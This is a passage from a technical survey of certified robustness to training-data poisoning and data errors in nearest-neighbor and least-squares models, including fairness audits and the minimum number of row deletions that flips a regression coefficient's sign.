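| HAR, phone motion data (9,784) | 97 | 71.8 | 26.8 | 0.8 | 71.7 | 0 |
| Letter, printed letters (18,999) | 190 | 5.6 | 94.4 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| MNIST (60,000) | 180 | 75.0 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 75.0 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR10 (50,000) | 150 | 36.0 | 64.0 | 0 | 36.0 | 10.0 |

On CIFAR10, the new method resolved 100% of the cases, compared with 36.0% for the 2022 method and 10.0% for the vote-gap formula. The new method certified the same share of predictions as the 2022 method, so its whole improvement over that method came from showing that the other 64% were not robust. On every dataset except Iris, the two methods' certified shares differed by less than one percentage point, so the 2022 method already certified nearly every prediction that could be certified.

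The comparison is too harsh on the vote-gap formula, because the formula certifies robustness to replaced examples, and replacing an example can do more damage than deleting one. The formula also cannot certify a budget of n unless k is at least 2n, so a small k is enough to explain the zeros.

The search is also slower, averaging 558 seconds per photograph on CIFAR10 and 47 seconds per digit on MNIST, while both earlier methods took about a second. Small budgets can be harder to settle than large ones. On MNIST, 10% of the predictions remained undecided at a budget of 1, compared with 2% at 180, presumably because many more removal sets work when the budget is large.

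Nearly all of the 50,000 photographs that the search may delete are genuine, so a prediction can be falsified even if the inserted examples didn't change it.

These results also depend on the candidate values of k. Li and colleagues give a range from 1 to a tenth of the training set's size but don't list the values they tried. If k = 1 is among them, a prediction can pass the quick check only when its nearest n + 1 examples all have the same label, so that the nearest remaining example still has that label after any n deletions. On CIFAR10, this would require the nearest 151 photographs to be of the same class, which is hard to believe for 36% of the test images, so the candidates probably didn't include the smallest values. Leaving them out makes certificates easier to obtain but may exclude the most accurate k.

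### When labels are wrong

In their fairness paper, Li and colleagues consider training data in which past prejudice has produced up to n wrong labels. Correcting a label doesn't move or remove any example, so the k nearest neighbors stay the same, and the cross-validation groups can too. The proof no longer has to cover the next n nearest examples, but each correction can narrow the vote gap by two.

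The method again bounds the error of each candidate k and keeps every value that could be selected. With more than two labels, the lower bound must account for which rivals lose votes. Suppose ten neighbors split 4, 4 and 2, the correct label has the two votes, and the budget is two flips. Flipping two votes from the same rival leaves the correct label tied with the other rival at four. Flipping one vote from each gives 3, 3 and 4, and the correct label wins. The method uses linear programming to determine whether any allowed set of flips makes the correct label win, after two faster tests have ruled out cases where none can.

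However, the algorithms as printed can discard a value of k that cross-validation would choose on the correct labels. They flip labels only among a held-out example's neighbors and compare the prediction with the example's recorded label, which may also be wrong. Suppose k = 3 makes ten errors and k = 9 makes eleven, and no single flip among the neighbors changes any of these results. The method then discards k = 9. Suppose also that for one held-out borrower labeled "repaid", k = 3 predicts "repaid" and k = 9 predicts "defaulted". If the true label is "defaulted", correcting it gives k = 3 eleven errors and k = 9 ten, so cross-validation chooses k = 9. Allowing for up to n more or n fewer errors for each candidate k would fix this.

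The fairness paper also asks for more than robustness to wrong labels. Individual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same if only a protected attribute of the applicant changes, such as gender. A stricter version, ε-fairness, also allows small changes to the other numerical features, up to ε_i for feature i. The distance from the applicant x to a training example t then lies in the range

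[ √Σ max(|x_i − t_i| − ε_i, 0)² , √Σ (|x_i − t_i| + ε_i)² ].

An example may be among the k nearest if the lower end of its distance range is no greater than the k-th smallest upper end among all the examples. In one of the paper's examples, where k = 3, four of the five examples meet this condition. If three of them repaid and one defaulted, the worst case is a vote of two to one, which a single flipped label could reverse.

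Li and colleagues tested this on six datasets, allowing other features to change by 1% of their range. The table shows the percentage of test inputs they certified, with gender as the protected attribute.

| Dataset (rows) | Wrong labels allowed | Wrong labels only | Also a change of gender | Also small changes to other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary (52) | 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Student grades (649) | 1 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 32.3 |
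| German credit (1,000) | 10 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| COMPAS (10,500) | 10 | 95.0 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| Loan default (30,000) | 50 | 83.2 | 73.3 | 64.4 |
| Adult Income (48,842) | 50 | 76.2 | 52.5 | 43.6 |

The method averaged at most about five seconds per input on every dataset. For the two smallest, Salary and Student, the robust predictions it missed can be counted by enumeration. With one wrong label, 50.0% of all Salary predictions and 70.8% of all Student predictions were robust. The budgets for COMPAS and Adult Income are both about 0.1% of the labels. At that level, Antidote-P certified a smaller share of predictions than this method did, though it was tested on decision trees and its own versions of both datasets.

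When race and gender were both protected and other features could change slightly, the method certified all the White women in COMPAS but only 52% to 62% of people in the other groups. In Adult Income, it certified 66.7% of non-White women and about a third of everyone else. Li and colleagues suggest that people in rare groups have more distant neighbors, so a small change in their features replaces fewer of those neighbors. Judging by percentages such as 33.3, 66.7 and 100, some of these groups probably contained only a handful of test inputs.

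## Least squares when training labels are changed

Least-squares regression gives each training label its own weight in a prediction, whereas a nearest-neighbor vote counts the k nearest labels equally and ignores the rest. An attacker who can change only labels cannot alter the least-squares weights, so we can calculate exactly how far he can move a prediction.

### A prediction as a weighted sum of labels

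Least-squares regression predicts a number, such as how many thousand dollars a borrower will repay. It multiplies each of the borrower's features by a coefficient and adds up the results. X is the table of training features, with one row per past borrower, y is the column of their labels, and θ is the column of coefficients. X includes a column of ones, whose coefficient is the intercept, a constant added to every prediction.

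The learner chooses the θ that minimizes the sum of squared errors, ‖Xθ − y‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives XᵀXθ = Xᵀy. If XᵀX has an inverse, the solution is

θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The prediction for a new input x is xᵀθ, which we can regroup as

xᵀθ = [xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ] y = z · y = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + ...

The vector z holds one weight per training example. It depends on x and the training features, but not on the labels y. Changing label i by d therefore changes the prediction by exactly z_i · d, regardless of any changes to the other labels. Decision trees lack this property because flipping one label can change a split, which can change the effect of every later flip.

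Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) had already written least-squares predictions this way in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Meyer and colleagues turned the formula into an exact test of the unmodified learner in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*.

### The worst change to l labels

Almost any change to a label moves a numerical prediction slightly, so the definition of robustness needs a tolerance ε. A prediction is robust if it stays within ε of its original value for every set of labels the attacker could produce. Suppose he can change up to l labels, each by at most Δ in either direction. (Δ is a number here, not a collection of training sets.) There are infinitely many ways to do this, but the largest possible shift is simply

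Δ × (the sum of the l largest values of |z_i|).

To prove the formula, let d_i be the change to label i. The prediction changes by the sum of the terms z_i · d_i. At most l of these terms are nonzero, and each has absolute value at most Δ|z_i|, so the total cannot exceed the value given by the formula. The attacker can reach this limit by picking the l labels with the largest |z_i| and moving each by Δ, up where z_i is positive and down where it is negative. Reversing these directions lowers the prediction by the same amount. Greedily changing the labels with the most influence is therefore optimal.

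Suppose four past borrowers had been in their jobs for 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, and repaid 0, 1, 1 and 3 thousand dollars. The fitted line has an intercept of −0.1 and a slope of 0.9, so the prediction for a new applicant with 3 years in the job is 2.6. The weights of the four labels are −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and indeed 0.1 · 1 + 0.4 · 1 + 0.7 · 3 = 2.6. With Δ = 1, these are the changes that lower the prediction most:

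| Labels changed | Change added at this step | Prediction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 3-year borrower's label falls from 3 to 2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | The 2-year borrower's label falls from 1 to 0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | The 0-year borrower's label rises from 0 to 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | The 1-year borrower's label falls from 1 to 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

With a tolerance of 1, the prediction is robust to one changed label but not to two. The table also contains the counterexample, which is the labels 0, 1, 0 and 2. A lender can retrain on them and get a prediction of 1.5.

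The same procedure finds the smallest number of label changes that breaks a prediction, by adding weights from largest to smallest until the shift exceeds the tolerance. The answers depend only on the ratio of Δ to ε.

### Limits that differ between labels

The lender may know more about which labels could be wrong. Meyer and colleagues let the user set a separate range of changes for each label. If a company suspects that it underpays women by up to $2,000, the user can let each woman's salary in the training data rise by up to $2,000 and keep the men's salaries fixed.

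The test then ranks labels by the most each one can contribute, which is z_i times the upper or lower end of its range, depending on the sign of z_i. It must do this separately for raising and lowering the prediction, because the largest possible increase and decrease can differ. If the four borrowers' labels could only rise, by up to 1 each, the applicant's prediction could go up by 1.2 but down by only 0.2. It could go down because the 0-year borrower's label has a negative weight, so raising that label flattens the line and lowers the prediction.

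For two classes, the learner fits the same formula to labels of 0 and 1, and predicts class 1 when the resulting score is at least 1/2. A flip can only lower a label from 1 to 0 or raise it from 0 to 1. If the four labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the applicant's score is 1.1. Flipping the last label lowers the score to 0.4, so one flip changes the predicted class. If the lender is certain of that label, the most damaging single flip is that of the 2-year borrower's label. It lowers the score only to 0.7, so the prediction is robust to one flip.

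Allowing labels between 0 and 1 would not help the attacker. A label's effect on the prediction is proportional to how much the label changes, so the worst change is always a full flip to the other class.

### Certifying many inputs with one box

The exact test computes and ranks a new set of weights for every input. Meyer and colleagues also give an approximate method that computes a range for each coefficient in θ once and reuses these ranges for every input. Each coefficient is also a weighted sum of the labels, so the greedy procedure gives its exact lowest and highest values. Together, the ranges form a box that contains every model the attacker could produce. For a new input, interval arithmetic on the box gives a range of predictions, and if that range lies within the tolerance, the prediction is robust.

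In the four-borrower example with one changed label, the intercept can be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.6 and the slope from 0.6 to 1.2. The box therefore gives a range of 1.0 to 4.2 for the prediction at 3 years, but the true range is 1.9 to 3.3. As a result, the method fails to certify a prediction that is robust at a tolerance of 1. The box's range is too wide because it pairs the highest intercept with the highest slope. The intercept reaches 0.6 only when the 0-year borrower's label rises, which also lowers the slope to 0.6.

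Meyer and colleagues prove that no smaller box would contain all the models, so the imprecision comes from using a box at all. The amount of imprecision depends on how the user measures the features. If we count years from their average of 1.5, the box gives exactly the true range for one changed label. For two changed labels, it gives a limit of 1.4 on the shift, when the true limit is 1.1.

With more features, the box treats more ranges as independent. On synthetic data with 10% of labels changed, going from three features to five lowered the share of inputs certified from 79.1% to 74.7% for the exact method and from 60.2% to 31.7% for the box.

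### How many predictions survive

Meyer and colleagues tested two-class prediction on COMPAS, on the images of ones and sevens, and on Income, a set of census records from Wisconsin labeled by whether a person earns more than $50,000. The table gives the percentage of test inputs whose predicted class stays the same under every allowed set of label flips.

| Dataset (training rows) | 0.1% of labels | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
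|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens (13,007) | 98.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 23.3 |
| COMPAS (4,936) | 96.2 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 46.6 | 17.9 |
| Income (26,153) | 91.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 4.8 |

Because the test is exact, every input not counted in these percentages has a known set of label flips that changes its prediction. For almost half the people in the Income test set, flipping about 260 well-chosen labels out of 26,153 would change the prediction.

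The COMPAS results don't show that linear models are more robust than trees. At 1% of flipped labels, Antidote-P certified only 3.0% of inputs for trees, but that figure is a lower bound. Random flipping changed only 15 of 100 tree predictions, so the tree's true robustness rate could be above or below the linear model's 72.8%.

The linear test is much faster than Antidote-P. On a 2020 laptop, it checked 10,000 Income inputs in 442 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds each. Antidote-P took 810 seconds for a single prediction on a census dataset of similar size, with 0.4% of labels flipped. The box took 22 seconds for the same 10,000 Income inputs.

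Meyer and colleagues also predicted exact incomes, with a tolerance of $2,000. When 1% of the labels could each be wrong by up to $4,000, 91.2% of predictions were robust. When the labels could be wrong by up to $10,000, 69.6% were robust, and doubling the share of wrong labels to 2% reduced this to 3.6%. In that last case, a prediction is robust only if the largest 2% of its weights add up to no more than 0.2, which is $2,000 divided by $10,000.

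In practice the learner is ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the quantity it minimizes. The weights become

z = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. (Meyer and colleagues write −λI, which must be a slip; Rosenfeld and colleagues have the plus sign.) A larger λ damps the directions in which the training examples vary least, and in those directions a few labels can otherwise tilt the model a long way. Accepting a loss of two percentage points in accuracy raised the robust share at 2% of flipped labels from 60.8% to 94.1% on the digits, from 23.3% to 58.9% on Income and from 46.6% to 61.1% on COMPAS.

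The box depends heavily on this extra regularization. With the most accurate model, it certified nothing on the digits.

### Differences between groups

For decision trees, Antidote-P certified about half of the White women in COMPAS and no Black people at 0.4% of flipped labels. The linear model shows no such gap at a similar budget of 0.5%, where 86.5% of predictions for Black people and 83.1% for White people were robust. The data alone therefore can't explain the gap in the tree results, and the learner or the looseness of the analysis must contribute.

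A gap between the two groups appears at larger budgets. With a 2% budget, the robust share was 40.3% for Black people and 56.6% for White people. With a 5% budget, the shares fell to 1.3% and 17.7%.

Meyer and colleagues suspect that groups with few training examples are less robust. Income data from five states fit this idea. The racial gap in robustness was large in Oregon and Wisconsin, where Black people make up 1.4% and 2.6% of the records, and small in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, where they make up almost a quarter. In synthetic data, a minority group also became less robust as it got smaller. COMPAS doesn't fit, since Black people are 51.4% of that dataset and still less robust at high budgets. Resampling COMPAS to contain equal numbers of Black and White people raised robustness for White people but did not change it for Black people.

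### Dataset multiplicity

Often nobody can say what the correct version of a training set would be. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, treat the collected dataset as one of many that might have been collected under slightly different circumstances. The user specifies the set of plausible datasets, and a model is trained on each one. A prediction suffers from dataset multiplicity if these models disagree about it.

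The term "dataset multiplicity" comes from predictive multiplicity, in which several models fit one dataset equally well but make different predictions for some people. Choosing a better model can help with predictive multiplicity, but the disagreement in dataset multiplicity starts with the data.

Formally, the set of plausible tables plays the same role as the attacker's possible training sets. The contribution is mainly in the kinds of data error the set can represent, such as a scale that misreads weights by up to 5 grams, exaggerated heights on dating profiles, and up to 20 people missing from an undersampled minority. The exact test still covers only wrong labels, so these other cases are defined but have no method for testing them.

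In another example, a company predicts a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If each woman's salary in the training data may be too low by up to $10,000, the corrected prediction could be anywhere from $68,000 to $83,000. The prediction can fall even though the corrections only raise salaries, again because some training labels have negative weights.

The paper adds a dataset of mortgage applications. With 0.1% of labels open to change, 93.9% of the model's predictions were robust, and with 1%, 61.3% were. The model was right only 61.9% of the time, so at the 0.1% level at least 32% of its predictions were both robust and wrong.

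Meyer and colleagues then compared two accounts of discrimination in the Income data. One allows only Black people's or women's labels to change, from low income to high, and the other allows only White people's or men's labels to change, from high to low. When 12% of labels could change, regardless of whose they were, no prediction was robust. Restricting the changes to Black people's labels made more than 95% of predictions robust, mainly because few of the records belong to Black people. Restricting them to White people's labels made more than 60% robust.

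In each case, restricting label changes to one group raised robustness most for people outside it. When only Black people's labels could change, robustness rose greatly for White people and modestly for Black people. We would expect this if the labels of similar people carry the most weight in a prediction. A lender who suspects errors in one group's records will therefore be able to certify the fewest predictions for that group.

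When a person's prediction isn't robust, Meyer and colleagues suggest abstaining, asking a human to decide, or giving the person the most favorable outcome in the range. They note that the last option fails when the number of loans or jobs is limited.

They also timed a mixed-integer solver on the same question. It took 499 seconds for 100 Income inputs and 617 seconds for 100 mortgage applications, while the greedy test took 2.5 and 7.5 seconds. They describe the solver as over 80% slower, but by their timings it is about 80 to 200 times slower.

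*Data as a Lever* (2025) goes beyond errors in the data and studies how ordinary processing choices, such as filling in missing values or choosing which examples to label, affect disagreement between models.

### Other learners with fixed label weights

Rosenfeld and colleagues had used the weighted sum to build a more robust classifier. It predicts the class that would win most often if each training label flipped at random with some small probability, a technique called randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing usually estimates the winner by sampling, but for a weighted sum of labels, a formula can bound the probabilities directly. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, the smoothed classifier was certified to classify 81.3% of test images correctly even if an attacker flipped up to 23 training labels. Up to 23 flips could change over 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions.

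The earlier smoothing method's certificates also involve no sampling, so Meyer and colleagues are unfair to claim determinism as an advantage of their own. Smoothing does differ in that it changes the learner, which lowers accuracy somewhat (94.5% instead of 99.1% on ones and sevens), and its bound can miss robust predictions.

The greedy test also works for kernel regression, which replaces products of features with a more flexible measure of similarity. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* proves this and extends the test to several classes. For each other class, the test counts the label flips needed to raise that class's score above the predicted class's, then takes the smallest count. A third class might overtake both first, but then the prediction has already changed, and the count for that class is no larger.

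In support vector machines, which try to separate two classes by the widest possible margin, the weight given to each training example depends on the labels. The exact test in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) is therefore a mixed-integer program, practical for only a few hundred training examples. With strong enough regularization, however, every example gets the same weight whatever its label, and the greedy test is exact again. On CIFAR10, the greedy test still certified some correct predictions with 1,000 labels flipped, or 2% of the training set.

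### Where the test stops

A certificate for least squares is weak evidence about other linear learners. Meyer and colleagues used their method to choose label flips that attack least squares, then retrained logistic regression, a more common classifier, on the altered labels. With 4% of labels flipped, the attack worked on 94% of the digits but only 5% of the Income inputs.

The weights are also fixed only if nothing else in training depends on the labels. The greedy test assumes a fixed λ, but changed labels can lead a user to choose a different λ, just as poisoned rows can lead to a different k in nearest neighbors.

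A narrow range of predictions may not contain the right answer. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) seeks guaranteed prediction ranges when an attacker has corrupted a limited number of training examples. To guarantee them, it assumes that the true relationship cannot change faster than a known rate as the features change. Least-squares certificates don't need this assumption because they describe only what the learner would have predicted.

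The most serious restriction is that the attacker may change only labels. Changing a feature or removing a row alters XᵀX, and therefore every weight. If the lender deletes the 3-year borrower from the example, the weight of the 2-year borrower's label rises from 0.4 to 1.33 and the prediction falls from 2.6 to 1.67. The combined effect of several deletions is no longer the sum of their individual effects, so ranking the rows by individual influence may not find the worst set.

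## Least squares when training rows are removed

Deleting a row changes XᵀX and so every label's weight, but the lender has to consider deletions in order to undo insertions. (If an attacker may add a row with any label he likes, no certificate is possible even at a budget of 1. A single new row at x can pull the prediction there as far as he wants.)

### The effect of one row

Row i has features x_i and label y_i. Its residual e_i is the label minus the model's prediction for that row. Its leverage h_ii, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the row's own label in that prediction.

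Deleting row i has the same effect as changing its label from y_i to p, where p is what the model retrained without that row predicts for x_i. If we put the row back with the label p, the retrained model fits the row without error and is therefore still the best fit.

Write d for this change, p − y_i. The old prediction for x_i was y_i − e_i, and changing the label by d moves it by h_ii · d. The new prediction is y_i + d, so

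y_i + d = y_i − e_i + h_ii · d, which gives d = −e_i / (1 − h_ii).

The prediction for any other input x moves by z_i · d, where z_i is the weight of label i in that prediction. Deleting row i therefore changes the prediction by

−z_i · e_i / (1 − h_ii).

The model trained on four borrowers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 years in their jobs and labels 0, 1, 1 and 3 predicted 2.6 for an applicant with 3 years. The formula gives the effect of each deletion without retraining.

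| Row deleted | Weight z_i | Residual e_i | Leverage h_ii | Change | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.07 | 2.67 |
| 1 year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 2.57 |
| 2 years | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.40 | 3.00 |
| 3 years | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.93 | 1.67 |

Deleting the 3-year borrower has the same effect as lowering his label from 3 to 1.67. Dividing by 1 − h_ii more than triples the effect here. If a row's leverage is 1, the formula divides by zero. This happens when a row is the only one with some feature, such as the only borrower from a certain town, because the remaining rows cannot determine that feature's coefficient.

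### Two rows that hide each other

Suppose five borrowers had been in their jobs for 0, 1, 2, 6 and 6 years and repaid 2, 1, 0, 4 and 4 thousand dollars. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5, so longer employment seems to go with higher repayment. Removing the two 6-year borrowers changes the slope to −1.

Deleting only one of the two rows barely changes the fitted line, because the other keeps it in place. The next table compares the actual slope after each deletion with the slope predicted by adding up the single-row effects.

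| Rows deleted | True slope | Slope expected from adding single effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The 2-year borrower | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| One 6-year borrower | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The 2-year borrower and one 6-year borrower | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| The 1-year and 2-year borrowers | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Both 6-year borrowers | −1.00 | 0.39 |

Deleting two of the five rows can make the slope negative, but adding up the effects of single deletions would not predict this. Four of the rows lower the slope when deleted alone, and those reductions total only 0.20, which is not enough to make it negative.

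To get the right answer, we must solve for both label changes together. If h_ij is the weight of label j in the prediction for row i, then deleting rows i and j is the same as changing their labels by the d_i and d_j that satisfy

(1 − h_ii) d_i − h_ij d_j = −e_i,
(1 − h_jj) d_j − h_ij d_i = −e_j.

Adding up the effects of single deletions leaves out the h_ij terms. The 6-year borrowers each have a residual of 0.3, and all the h values for this pair are 0.481. When we delete one of them, we divide 0.3 by 1 − 0.481, or 0.519. When we delete both, we divide 0.3 by 1 − 2 · 0.481, or 0.0375. Each label then changes by −8, and the slope falls by 1.5.

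Statisticians call this problem masking. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) distinguishes joint influence, where rows with small individual effects have a large effect together, from masked influence, where a row looks unimportant until other rows are gone. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) finds that ranking rows by individual influence can also pick the wrong set when influence is measured on a prediction instead of a coefficient.

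Deleting the most damaging row, retraining and repeating does not always help. In the example, this greedy procedure deletes the 2-year borrower and then the 1-year borrower, which leaves a slope of 0.33, and no further deletion can make the slope negative.

### The fewest rows that flip a sign

Most research on deleting rows from a regression comes from statistics and economics, where there need not be an attacker. An economist usually cares about one coefficient, such as the effect of access to loans on business profit, and above all about whether it is positive or negative. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how much data one would have to drop to change such a conclusion. Auditing a coefficient's sign means finding the smallest number of rows whose deletion flips it.

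They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse results from several prominent economics studies, even when the standard errors were small. One of these studies was a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) that covered over 16,500 households in Mexico. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) report in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that dropping 15 of these households changed the result to a statistically significant one with the opposite sign.

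Broderick and colleagues instead use influence scores. A row's score is the rate at which the coefficient changes as we begin to reduce that row's weight in the regression. For least squares, the score is the one-row formula with z_i replaced by label i's weight in the coefficient and without the division by 1 − h_ii. Their method ranks the rows by score and adds up the largest scores, which takes little longer than fitting the regression once.

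The total is only an estimate. In the four-borrower example, the 3-year borrower's score for one prediction is −0.28, but deleting him lowers that prediction by 0.93. Broderick and colleagues therefore rerun the regression once without the chosen rows. If the sign flips, the number of rows deleted is an upper bound on the smallest number needed. If it doesn't flip, some other set of the same size might still flip it. A certificate requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no smaller set works.

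Some published studies have confused the two bounds. Eubank and Fresh, who studied incarceration in the American South, reported that at least 19% of their data would have to be removed to change their result. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that removing 28 of the 504 rows, less than 6%, was enough. Martinez, who compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, reported a figure of 5%, but Freund and Hopkins needed to remove only about 3%. They suspect that numerical problems in the older software explain much of the difference, since their own implementation of influence scores changed the incarceration result by removing only 33 rows.

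Huang and colleagues looked for failures that would occur in ordinary data with no attacker. Influence scores leave out the division by 1 − h_ii, so they can fail on a single row with very high leverage and a small residual. They can also fail on a small clump of rows far from the others, like the two 6-year borrowers. The only approximation that passed all of the tests was greedy deletion with the exact one-row effect recomputed at every step. Huang and colleagues also recommend it for its speed, but the example of the five borrowers shows that passing those tests does not make it a certificate.

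### Exact answers for a few features

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) gave the first methods with guarantees in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*. Their methods let the auditor delete fractions of rows, so each row keeps a weight w_i between 0 and 1. The minimum number of rows deleted is never larger with fractions than with whole rows, so a lower bound on the fractional minimum is also a certificate for whole rows.

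Their approach starts from the fit that the auditor hopes to reach. Set the coefficient in question to 0, choose values for all the others, and let r_i be the error of this model on row i. The model is a best fit to the weighted data exactly when

Σ w_i r_i x_i = 0.

For a fixed choice of the other coefficients, this condition is linear in the weights, so a linear program can find the largest total weight that can be kept. The problem is hard because there are infinitely many such choices.

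Moitra and Rohatgi reduce the search for the best row weights to a finite problem by showing that these weights depend only on the order of n numbers, one for each row. With d features, only n^O(d) of the n! conceivable orders can occur. A general procedure for systems of polynomial inequalities then gives the exact answer in time n^O(d³). This is polynomial in the number of rows when d is fixed, but the exponent grows so fast with d that the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

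Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because no exact algorithm runs in time n^o(d) under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, which is to find the largest number of n given equations v_i · λ = c_i that a single λ can satisfy. Each equation becomes a training row with features (c_i, v_i) and label c_i. The coefficients (1, 0, ..., 0) fit every row perfectly, so a best fit still has no error after any deletions. Its first coefficient can therefore be 0 exactly when the remaining equations have a common solution. Finding the fewest deletions that allow a first coefficient of 0 thus also finds the largest number of equations that a single λ can satisfy.

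For actual use, Moitra and Rohatgi designed two approximations:

- PartitionAndApprox divides the possible coefficients into regions where each row's error keeps its sign and most errors stay about the same size. It solves one linear program per region. The time is roughly n^d.
- NetApprox solves a linear program for each point of a grid of possible coefficients. The size of the grid grows exponentially with d but does not depend on n.

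The accuracy guarantees of PartitionAndApprox and NetApprox require that few rows lie very close to any one candidate fit. The implemented versions lack those guarantees, but PartitionAndApprox still always produces a valid lower bound and NetApprox a valid upper bound.

They tested both on Boston Housing, a dataset of 506 census tracts, by regressing house values on every ordered pair of features. In 116 of the 156 regressions, the two bounds were within a factor of two. Some signs flipped after fewer than 10 deletions, while others were certified against deleting more than half the data.

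In one regression, greedy deletion removed 90% of the rows before the effect of large-lot zoning disappeared, but NetApprox needed to remove only 27%. The zoning feature was zero for 73% of the tracts, and NetApprox deleted all the others. With no variation left in the feature, a coefficient of 0 fits as well as any other, which overturns the result under Moitra and Rohatgi's definition. The certified lower bound was 8%, so the smallest fraction of rows whose removal overturns the result is still uncertain by a factor of about three.

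### A solver, a shortcut and a spectral bound

Freund and Hopkins give the same condition to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, with each w_i either 0 or 1 and the coefficient restricted to zero or less. The solver maximizes the number of rows kept. The problem is not linear because the weights multiply the unknown coefficients, but Gurobi can split it into cases and bound each one.

On the Boston regressions, Gurobi brought the two bounds within 1% of each other in 92% or 94% of cases (the paper gives both figures). This took about 8 minutes in total, compared with about 12 for Moitra and Rohatgi's less precise methods. With more features, Gurobi still finds small sets but often can't rule out smaller ones. It gave no useful lower bound for the incarceration data (48 features) or the night-lights data (211 features).

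Solver results also need checking. On the Mexican microcredit data, Gurobi at first returned 0 as the optimal number of deletions, although the correct number is 1. Freund and Hopkins had to add a constraint requiring at least one deletion.

For a regression with a single yes/no feature, they found a much faster exact method. The slope is the average label of the "yes" group minus that of the "no" group. For a given number of deletions from each group, deleting the highest "yes" labels and the lowest "no" labels lowers the slope the most. Suppose the labels are 6, 3, 3 and 3 in the "yes" group and 3, 3, 3 and 0 in the "no" group, so the slope is 3.75 − 2.25 = 1.5. Deleting either the 6 or the 0 lowers it to 0.75, and deleting both lowers it to 0. There are at most k + 1 ways to divide k deletions between the groups, and binary search finds the smallest k that works. The total time is O(n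 log n).

In less than a second, this method settled all seven microcredit studies that Freund and Hopkins examined. Influence scores had found the smallest set in five of them and a set one household too large in the other two. In the Mexican study, deleting a single household out of 16,560 flips the sign. A similar method handles before-and-after comparisons of a treated and an untreated group. On a well-known dataset about the minimum wage and fast-food jobs, it proved within a second that the answer is 10, while Gurobi had only narrowed it to between 6 and 10 after half an hour.

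For other regressions, they tried a spectral bound, which uses the largest singular values of matrices built from the data. If β is the coefficient, the fraction of rows that must go to flip its sign is at least

β² / (s√C₁ + |β|√C₂)².

Here s² is the coefficient's entry on the diagonal of the inverse of XᵀX/n. C₁ is large if rows with extreme features have big errors, and C₂ is large if a few rows account for much of the variation in some direction. The bound holds because a fraction ε of the rows can contribute at most √ε times the root-mean-square over all rows.

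On 1,000 artificial rows with four features, the spectral method proved that at least 102 deletions were necessary, and the smallest set known to suffice had 409 rows. Gurobi did not prove any lower bound on this dataset. On the real data, the spectral bound was weak. For example, it was 3 in a Bosnian microcredit study where the true minimum is 13.

### Bounds for regressions with many features

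Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, separate the easy part of a deletion from the hard part. Their method, ACRE, first rescales the features so that XᵀX is the identity matrix. If T is the set of deleted rows and M is what XᵀX becomes without them, the coefficients change by exactly

−M⁻¹ · Σ e_i x_i, summed over the rows in T.

With few deletions, M is still close to the identity. ACRE replaces it with the identity to get a first-order effect, which is the sum of the influence scores. For this sum, greedy ranking finds the worst k rows exactly. It then bounds the error of the replacement for every possible set of k rows:

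|true effect − first-order effect| ≤ A · B / (1 − C).

A, B and C are each an upper bound on the length of a sum of k vectors, one for each deleted row. A bounds the sum of the products of residuals and features, B bounds the rows' contributions in the direction of the coefficient in question, and C bounds the share of XᵀX that k rows can account for.

Finding the longest such sum exactly is also hard, so ACRE computes an upper bound. The squared length of a sum of k vectors is a sum of k² inner products. For each row, ACRE adds up the k largest inner products with all rows, including itself, and then adds up the k largest of these totals. The rows that give the largest inner products may differ from one row to the next, so the bound can be too high but never too low. The whole procedure takes O(n²d + n² log n) time, without the exponential dependence on d.

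C measures the danger of masking. For the five borrowers and k = 2, C is 0.9625, because the two 6-year borrowers account for nearly everything in one direction. The denominator is 0.0375, the same as in the exact calculation, and the bound is very loose. ACRE can't prove anything once C reaches 1.

This happens quickly when a regression includes categories such as countries, each with its own 0/1 column. Deleting all the rows for one country leaves its column all zeros, so M has no inverse. The night-lights data has eight rows for Montenegro, so ACRE could certify the result against at most seven deletions, even though losing Montenegro need not affect the coefficient that Martinez cared about.

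A second method, OHARE, avoids this problem by removing the categories first. It subtracts each category's average from the features and labels of its rows, then runs the regression on what is left. This gives the same coefficients for the other features, but deleting rows now also shifts the category averages. OHARE bounds this extra effect for each category and each number of deletions in it, then uses dynamic programming to find the worst way to distribute k deletions across the categories.

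The table compares the certified minimum with the smallest set that anyone had found. "Exact" means that the two are equal.

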